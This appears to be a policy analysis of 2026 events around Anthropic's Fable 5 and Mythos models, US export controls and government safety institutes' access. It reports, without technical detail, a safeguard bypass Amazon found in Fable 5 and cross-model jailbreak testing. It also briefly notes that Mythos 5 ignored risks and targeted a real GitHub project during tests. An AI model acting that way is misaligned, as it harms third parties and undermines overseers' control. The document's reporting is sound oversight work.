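In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. According to a letter from Khanna, he was out after four days. MeriTalk relates a Washington Post report that the White House had him removed after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account from a department official, who said Burns was still being onboarded when the department selected someone else. The two accounts are compatible, because the department could have selected someone else on instructions from the White House.

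If the Post is right, this was not an ordinary conflict-of-interest decision, which would have depended on whether Burns still had a financial interest in Anthropic and would have treated a former Google employee the same way. Khanna, a Democrat, wrote that many people attributed the removal to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Excluding people because of one disfavoured employer shrinks an already small pool of candidates and does little to make officials independent of the industry as a whole, though a president is entitled to want officials he trusts.

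His replacement, Chris Fall, was a government scientist who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. The administration gave no reason when he left in July, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Commerce called it a resignation, but Khanna cited reports that the White House had forced Fall out as well.

### The Pentagon's blacklist

The hostility had grown out of a contract. Anthropic would not let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose and argued that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate. This argument is serious because voters can remove a government but not a software company. The Pentagon could have bought from another company. Instead, in late February and early March 2026, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a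 label for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems.

Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made under a different statute while it considered the case, giving more weight to the military's wartime needs than to one company's financial losses. Neither ruling was a final decision on whether the designation was lawful, and in mid-June Anthropic was still blacklisted, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

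This dispute was about what a customer could do with a model, not about facts that Anthropic had hidden. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reports that it still deepened animosity towards the company among Trump's technology officials before they had to decide about Fable 5.

### The Fable 5 directive

Anthropic was in close contact with the government before it released Fable 5. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's staff together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

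A person close to Anthropic said the government had approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Executive Order 14409, signed a week earlier, contains no approval procedure, so any approval must have been informal. An official may have said he had no objection, and the company may have taken this to mean more than he intended.

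#### A call from Amazon

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within two days of its launch and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call scheduled about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Nolan's account comes from two people familiar with Amazon. A separate source confirmed to Reuters that Jassy was among the technology leaders who had raised concerns about Anthropic's models with senior officials. Amazon would not discuss the conversations but did not deny them.

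Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, Nolan reports, but the government acted against only one company.

On Friday 12 June officials told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Amodei spoke to Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, among others, and argued that the bypass was narrow. At 5:21pm the company received Lutnick's letter. It required a licence to supply either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including Anthropic's employees, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

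Most versions of the story mention a period of ninety minutes, but they differ on what it was. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, ninety minutes passed between the directive and the shutdown, while in Nolan's account, officials gave Anthropic a ninety-minute deadline before the directive.

#### Two versions of the same day

The government's main reason, given in Lutnick's letter, was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. Sacks, by then an outside adviser, defended the decision in a post that Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises. He wrote that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. He added that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon and was now putting a consumer product ahead of safety. He denied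 that the decision was connected to the Pentagon dispute.

Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had warned Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of the new executive order.

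| Point in dispute | Officials and their allies | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| How serious the bypass was | It opened the full hacking ability of the stronger model | It exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find |
| The response to the warning | Amodei refused to fix or withdraw the model | The company never refused to fix anything, and the first call contained no details |
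| Contact on 12 June | Officials begged for hours, and heard that Amodei was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes |
| The decision to launch | Anthropic knew that a jailbreak was possible and went ahead | The government explicitly approved the launch |
| Chinese access to Mythos | It was part of the reason for the controls | Officials did not raise it in the talks about the bypass |

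Anthropic's best-known complaint was that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Its statement also said that it had watched a demonstration of the technique and read a report that it believed was the basis for the directive, so by that evening it knew roughly what the problem was. Its main objection was that officials had not put their case in writing, so it could not respond point by point. It accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wanted a statutory process based on technical facts.

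Anthropic's technical case is better documented than the government's. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but outsiders can repeat them on commercially available models. The government has made its technical case mainly through anonymous briefings and Sacks's post.

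Officials had a stronger argument about timing. A company with real expertise had warned them about a model that Anthropic itself had described as dangerous without its safeguards. Intervening by mistake would cost Anthropic some days of sales, while a foreign intelligence service might use the model if officials wrongly waited. That supports a short pause to check the report, and an administration official told Axios that the government had first asked for one.

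The form of the restriction is harder to defend. The order covered British and Canadian researchers on Anthropic's staff, while other companies' models that could find the same flaws stayed on sale. Export-control experts also told Reuters that the department's legal authority was in doubt because the rules don't control remote access, which is how nearly everyone uses these models.

#### How access returned

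Talks took place almost every day. On 15 June three senior members of Anthropic's technical staff were due at the Commerce Department, and officials planned further meetings with the CIA and the president's science adviser. By then, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, had asked the government to lift the restrictions. In a letter on 18 June, Rep. Liccardo's office questioned this new use of export-control powers.

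Anthropic trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests. According to the company, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI held that view of the old safeguards, it is hard to reconcile with the alarm that led to the directive, but CAISI has not published its findings.

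On 26 June the government let a group of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick gave three reasons in his letter: Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if the company did not keep these commitments.

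Anthropic's own list of commitments went further. The company promised to give designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to have its engineers help the testers. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, show them its misuse reports before publication, and provide computing power for government research. Eighteen days of pressure had produced promises about information that were more specific than any public pledge since 2023. But only Anthropic made them, and it did so to the government that had just shut down its main product.

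OpenAI was meanwhile limiting GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Altman remarked that this wasn't quite the process the company thought best.

### CAISI's informal line to the White House

CAISI had a testing agreement with Anthropic, but it has little visible role in accounts of the decision to act. The officials on the calls were cabinet secretaries and White House staff, and CAISI appears only later, when it tested the repair. In July the White House also left CAISI out of GOLD EAGLE, the vulnerability clearinghouse, although the wider Commerce Department took part.

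By November CAISI had moved closer to the White House, though not through any published order. Two former officials told the AP about its informal reporting line, speaking anonymously to protect current staff. The Information later reported plans for White House co-management, which makes their account more credible.

An informal arrangement leaves few records for Congress or a court to examine. If a White House official phones to ask for a change to a finding, there may be no memo for a committee to request. The arrangement could also help, since a tester who could call Bessent directly might have explained to him in June how narrow the Amazon bypass was.

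A company that gives CAISI an unreleased model now has to assume that people who negotiate with it on contracts and export controls will learn how the model performed. Some of them may be opponents from earlier disputes. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who dealt with Anthropic over military use, now serves on Trump's Super Intelligence Force.

CAISI's purpose is also less clear. The companies are promoting their own private evaluators, and Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked the Associated Press what role government testing then plays. By early December, the administration had not publicly answered him.

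### What companies may have learned

No developer has explained how these events changed what it tells officials, so the lessons that follow are inferences. Some point towards more candour. Officials accused Anthropic of brushing off bad news that someone else had brought them, not of volunteering any. A company that watched this might decide to report its own weaknesses before a partner does, and to have an engineer ready to explain them at short notice. Tone evidently matters too. One person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might be an attitude fix after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

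Companies could conclude that they should describe their models' capabilities in less dramatic terms. Anthropic had warned more loudly than its rivals about what Mythos could do, and Sacks used this against it. A developer that had described the same model less dramatically might have attracted less attention. Testing may also look less worthwhile, because giving two governments weeks of access did not protect Fable 5. In theoretical models of repeated dealings, a company stays candid partly because it values good relations with the institute. Those relations are worth less if the institute has no say when the White House acts.

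Amazon's part in the affair may make developers warier of their partners. Outside testers who can phone a cabinet secretary make hidden weaknesses more likely to come out, which is good for officials. But a developer could respond by sharing less with those testers or adding confidentiality terms, and officials would then lose a source of information that worked in June.

Two companies have still publicly disclosed safety concerns about their models since then. A month after it got its models back, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the company's highest risk level for hacking. Both companies may have had other reasons for disclosing this, including the chance that someone else would reveal the facts first.

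If companies now worry most about displeasing Washington, they may tell foreign institutes less. UK AISI helped test Fable 5 before its launch in June, but by September Anthropic was giving nobody outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic may simply have been complying with a White House request, so a better test of its candour would be how many jailbreaks it has reported to the government since 30 June, and how soon it reported them.

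## Which governments get access, and why

Before Mythos 5.1, foreign governments had already had to do without another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. When Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, officials in many countries wanted to know what it could do to their banks and ministries, but few could try it. Their governments all wanted the same model within a few months, so the differences in how Anthropic treated them are some evidence of what gets a government access.

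### Who could examine Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave the model to 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and to about 40 other organisations. Members of the programme, Project Glasswing, used it to find vulnerabilities in their own software.

The US government heard about the model early. In the week before the launch, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI about the security of their models, according to aicentral's newsletter *The Zero-Day Monster*. Anthropic also said it was in ongoing talks with American officials. Neither statement shows that an American agency had tested the model by then.

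UK AISI had tested the model, and published its results within a week of the launch. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* describes the institute as the only non-American body with access to judge the model's safety.

Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies elsewhere in Europe, and only Germany's, the BSI, confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about the model. According to Antena 3's *Mythos, AI-ul capabil de atacuri cibernetice la scară largă*, a Romanian summary of Politico's report, the talks began some weeks before the announcement. The BSI's head said the talks had given the agency significant insight into how the model worked, but it had not tested the model. A Dutch official said that without technical details, agencies could hardly check how serious the flaws found by Mythos were.

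The EU AI Office was in regular contact with Anthropic under the Code of Practice. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that the Commission did not answer when asked whether those talks covered Mythos or whether the office had access to it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would not say whether it was in contact with Anthropic.

#### Japan's shorter wait

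Japan had no access in April either, but it waited less than two months. During a visit to Tokyo that ended on 13 May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the government that it and the country's financial institutions would have the model within two weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Japan government to get access to Anthropic's latest AI*. Two days after he left, Anthropic's head of global affairs met the ruling party's cybersecurity chief and promised to cooperate. On 2 June, about a week later than Bessent had said, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme, including Japan's government and several Japanese banks (*Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*).

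Japan wanted to use Mythos to find weaknesses in its financial system. A bank that uses the model this way learns a lot about its own software, but not how well Anthropic's safeguards hold or whether the model stays within the limits of a task. UK AISI had access so that it could answer such questions. Both countries would be included in a count of governments "with access", but only the British kind of access does much to reduce the information asymmetry between a developer and the state.

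#### Europe's longer one

Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May, then spent months negotiating its type and scope. Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reports that the company told the Commission it needed the US government's permission to share the model, so the Commission raised the matter with Washington. That was at least ten days before the June directive put a licence requirement in writing.

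The directive worsened access for nearly everyone abroad. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, asked the United States to explain the suspension (ABC Color's *Japón pide explicaciones a EE.UU. por restricciones de uso de la IA*, 2026). Some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept the Preview version. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that ENISA was cut off. But Bloomberg later reported that ENISA's access was still under negotiation at that point, so the agency probably lost an offer of access rather than access it already had.

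On 26 June, the US government relented and allowed Anthropic to release Mythos to more than 100 American companies and institutions (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*, 2026). ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, over three months after the first offer. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get (Business Standard, *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release*, 2026).

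OpenAI moved faster with the same governments. The EU had access to its GPT-5.5-Cyber model in May, and Japan's large banks had access by the end of that month. Nothing about European or Japanese officials had changed between the two companies' decisions, so either OpenAI was more willing to share, or the US government was less concerned about its model.

### The British dispute of September 2026

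Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved American organisations only. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times as reporting that this was the first time a major model had been kept from UK AISI before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received it. CAISI is the obvious comparable body, though The Next Web's account does not name it. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave UK AISI no explanation.

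In the same week, UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The Cabinet Office pointed to this test when ITPro asked about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had reportedly withheld from the institute (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). De Zoete similarly told MPs that the institute's relationships still let it test models that marked a jump in the industry's capabilities.

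Anthropic had previously given government testers access much earlier. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the company said in 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, in configurations that no customer saw, and with internal data about its filters.

#### A request from the White House

The most likely reason for the change is ONCD's request, reported by Politico on 24 September, that new models go to American testers before British ones. A senior official said the White House wanted to secure American systems first and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

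The official described a queue, which could still be consistent with the early British test of Astra. If American testers had finished with Astra by late August, UK AISI could have come second and still had access before the public. For Mythos 5.1, which had no public release date, coming second could mean waiting indefinitely. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners as quickly as possible.

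It isn't clear that UK AISI lost access to any model besides Mythos 5.1 because of the request. On 22 September Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro took the request to cover these models, but the British official who spoke to Bloomberg confirmed only that the request existed. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, and they seldom confirm anything on this subject. In January an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI their latest models, as Google had done with Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government gave no running commentary on the models it tested (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Outsiders have no list of the models the institute normally gets, so they can't tell how much access it lost.

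#### The announcement of 12 October

The dispute ended, or at least went quiet, with a speech by Narayan on 12 October. He said Britain had worked with the US government to "retain" access to the most powerful models before release, and that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The press described a reversal, and LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* recounts a Telegraph report that Washington had changed course after Narayan lobbied it. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles that had brought ministers and technology executives together.

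Naming Argon was weak evidence that the problem had gone away, because Politico's report concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, and nobody had suggested that Google was withholding access. Better evidence for OpenAI came later, when the company said that the institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch. The evidence for Anthropic is thinner. Its joint review with UK AISI, published on 23 October and described by Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, shows that the two were still working together. But the review was about Mythos 5's behaviour in July, and nobody has publicly confirmed that British testers received Mythos 5.1.

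Neither government has published any terms. Narayan told Bloomberg that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit).

### Capacity beside access

The table lists the main elements of regulator capacity alongside what each body got. A dash means there is no figure comparable with the British one.

| Body | Yearly budget | Technical staff | Security clearance | Power over developers | Leading developers at home | Relation to the US | Mythos-class models |
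|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million | – | Tests in classified settings | None | Most of them | Part of its government | Tested Fable 5's safeguards; probably had Mythos 5.1 |
| UK AISI | About £66 million | More than 100 | Works with the intelligence agency GCHQ's cybersecurity arm | None | Google DeepMind, under American ownership | Ally | Had Preview and Fable 5 before release; not Mythos 5.1 |
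| EU AI Office | – | – | – | Can demand documents and access; the Commission can fine | Mistral | Mostly allied states | None confirmed |
| ENISA | – | – | – | None over AI developers | Mistral | Mostly allied states | Mythos 5 from September; not 5.1 |
| Germany's BSI | – | – | Protects classified government systems | Limited | None at this level | Ally | Briefed in April, no test |
| Japan's government | – | – | – | Can ask, but not fine | Sakana AI, a start-up | Ally | Defensive use from June |
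| Cyberspace Administration of China | – | – | – | Can block a public launch | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai | Rival | None known |

The British figures come from Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column that also says the government gave UK AISI £240 million in 2025. The CAISI figure comes from the AP. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI a worrying precedent because UK AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI.

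Security clearance is the hardest factor to compare across governments, because agencies rarely publish how many of their AI specialists may read secret material. Clearance may matter a good deal for tests that draw on secret intelligence, and this favours the US and UK over the EU.

### Skill

A developer has good reasons to choose competent testers. They find weaknesses it can fix, they cost it little, and customers trust a respected institute's verdict more than the developer's own. UK AISI's early tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra fit this explanation. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations that had access to both Mythos and Fable before release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

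UK AISI's skill also attracts other governments. After the Mythos evaluation, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said many countries wanted to learn from the institute, and named France, Germany and Canada as partners for British work on AI security (ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* announced an agreement between the two countries' institutes. A country that cannot get a model may therefore learn some of the lessons from a partner that can. How much it learns depends on the nondisclosure agreements that bind UK AISI's staff.

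But the institute was no less skilled in September, when it did not get Mythos 5.1, than in June, when it helped test Fable 5. CAISI, which has an eighth of the institute's funding, apparently did receive the model. Germany's BSI, a large agency full of security specialists, got only a briefing. Skill seems to affect which foreign body a company chooses once it is free to choose one.

Skill may also come partly from access. Testers learn by working on the best models, and an institute shut out for a year would fall behind however well it paid. The British case suggests that money came before regular access. The new institute already had its money in 2024. That year, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs complained that the institute could not get some developers' models, and it asked the next government to name those that had refused.

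### Legal power

Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, drew the opposite conclusion from the events of September. He wrote that an institute that depends on developers volunteering for testing "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

Events in Europe support him slightly. ENISA had Mythos 5 by 10 September, less than six weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers began. But Anthropic had made its offer in May, before those powers existed, and ENISA doesn't hold them. The EU didn't get Mythos 5.1 either.

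A more basic difficulty is that a foreign developer may be able to avoid a country's law by not supplying its model there. Anthropic supplied Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States, so it could argue that the AI Act, which covers models supplied in Europe, did not apply. A British testing law would have the same problem. If Britain banned the sale of untested models, a company could comply by not selling its model there. Such a law would still be useful for mass-market products like ChatGPT, which no large developer wants to withdraw from a country of nearly 70 million people.

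### The home government

Most of what happened from May onwards fits a third explanation, that the developer's home government decides who gets access. Bessent promised Japan access. Anthropic told Brussels it needed permission. The June directive cut off foreign users and let Washington decide when they would regain access. In September a White House office asked two companies to wait, and one apparently did.

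Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects more of this. He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and he called any British strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". He may be right about the trend, but an announcement of continued British access came within about five weeks of his remark, which suggests that an ally with something to offer can bargain.

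The explanation fits earlier years less well. In the spring of 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reportedly withheld their models from UK AISI without any known instruction from the US government, which was then building a joint testing programme with the British. In April 2026 Anthropic seems to have drawn up the Glasswing list largely by itself. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher, objected at the time that companies, rather than regulators, were making such decisions. By September the companies had less say, though probably not in the way Bengio wanted.

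The next table shows how the main cases bear on each explanation.

| Case | Skill | Legal power | Home government |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI tests Mythos Preview, April | Fits | Doesn't fit | Unclear |
| The BSI gets a briefing but no test, April | Doesn't fit | Unclear | Unclear |
| Japan gets Mythos Preview, June | Unclear | Doesn't fit | Fits |
| UK AISI tests GPT-6 Astra, late summer | Fits | Doesn't fit | Fits if American testers went first |
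| ENISA gets Mythos 5, September | Unclear | Fits in part | Fits in part |
| UK AISI goes without Mythos 5.1 | Doesn't fit | Fits | Fits |
| ENISA goes without Mythos 5.1 | Unclear | Doesn't fit | Fits |
| CAISI apparently gets Mythos 5.1 | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Fits |

The cases are easiest to reconcile if access is decided in two stages. The home government first decides which countries may get access to a model, a stage that hardly existed before 2026. The company then chooses among the permitted bodies, usually preferring those that can do something useful with the model.

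### How Chinese developers deal with their own regulators

In China, developers' home government is also the one with legal power over them. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC had recorded 302 such services by the end of 2024. Officials may ask a provider to explain the source and scale of its training data and how its algorithm works, and the provider must cooperate.

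The company first tests its own model. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones. The second limit stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything. Officials then run their own checks. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that the Cyberspace Administration of China was putting batches of questions to models from ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot, many of them about politics and President Xi.

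A Chinese developer therefore has to meet with its regulator, and small companies have to file as well as large ones. Judged by the rules alone, this system looks stronger than anything in London or Washington, though the regulator mostly asks about forbidden content. The question test covers what a model will say, so a model could pass it and still be able to take over a company's network. The rules also exempt systems not offered to the public in China, so they miss models that only a company's own engineers use, as California's reporting duties largely do.

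Chinese officials may also learn about hacking from mandatory reports of security flaws. Since 2021, a company that finds a flaw in its own product has had two days to report it to China's industry ministry. Constantin (2026) reports in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* that 360 Security in Beijing and Sakana AI in Tokyo each launched a model in June 2026 that they presented as an alternative to Mythos. Neither company's comparison proves that its model is as capable as Mythos. But if 360 Security's model is good at finding flaws, the ministry could receive many more flaw reports, regardless of what the company reports about the model itself.

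China is weak evidence that legal power is a separate cause of access. Apart from a list of approved services, the filings there are not public, so outsiders cannot judge how candid the companies are. The companies its regulator oversees are also based in China and cannot easily leave, which is not true of Anthropic in the EU.

### How much so few cases can establish

The seven bodies differ in at least six ways, so almost any explanation will fit several of them. Most of the cases also involve the same company in the same year. Anthropic's relations with the White House were unusually bad, and a company on better terms might have shared Mythos 5.1 with London or fought harder to do so.

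The withholding of Mythos 5.1 is the most informative case, because it allows a comparison of UK AISI with itself a few months earlier, when its staff, budget and legal powers were much the same. Anthropic has never explained the decision, so any explanation is an inference. The White House is the best one available, given Politico's report and because the alternatives seem less likely. In August the institute had published an embarrassing account of what Mythos 5 did during its July tests, on a range that the institute had left open to the internet. Anthropic could have held back the next model out of annoyance, or because it doubted British security. But OpenAI's model had misbehaved in the same tests and OpenAI still handed over Astra, while Anthropic went on to publish the joint review.

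The dates of the GPT-6 Astra tests would help most. If American officials finished testing before UK AISI began, the official's account of a queue is right. If UK AISI started first, the policy did not apply to "every" model, and the difference must come from something about Anthropic or Mythos.

Even a complete list of dates would not show whether a developer tells a well-staffed office more than a poorly staffed one. Fable 5 is the best case for checking this, because American and British officials both examined it before launch. Someone with access to both governments' files could compare what Anthropic sent to each.
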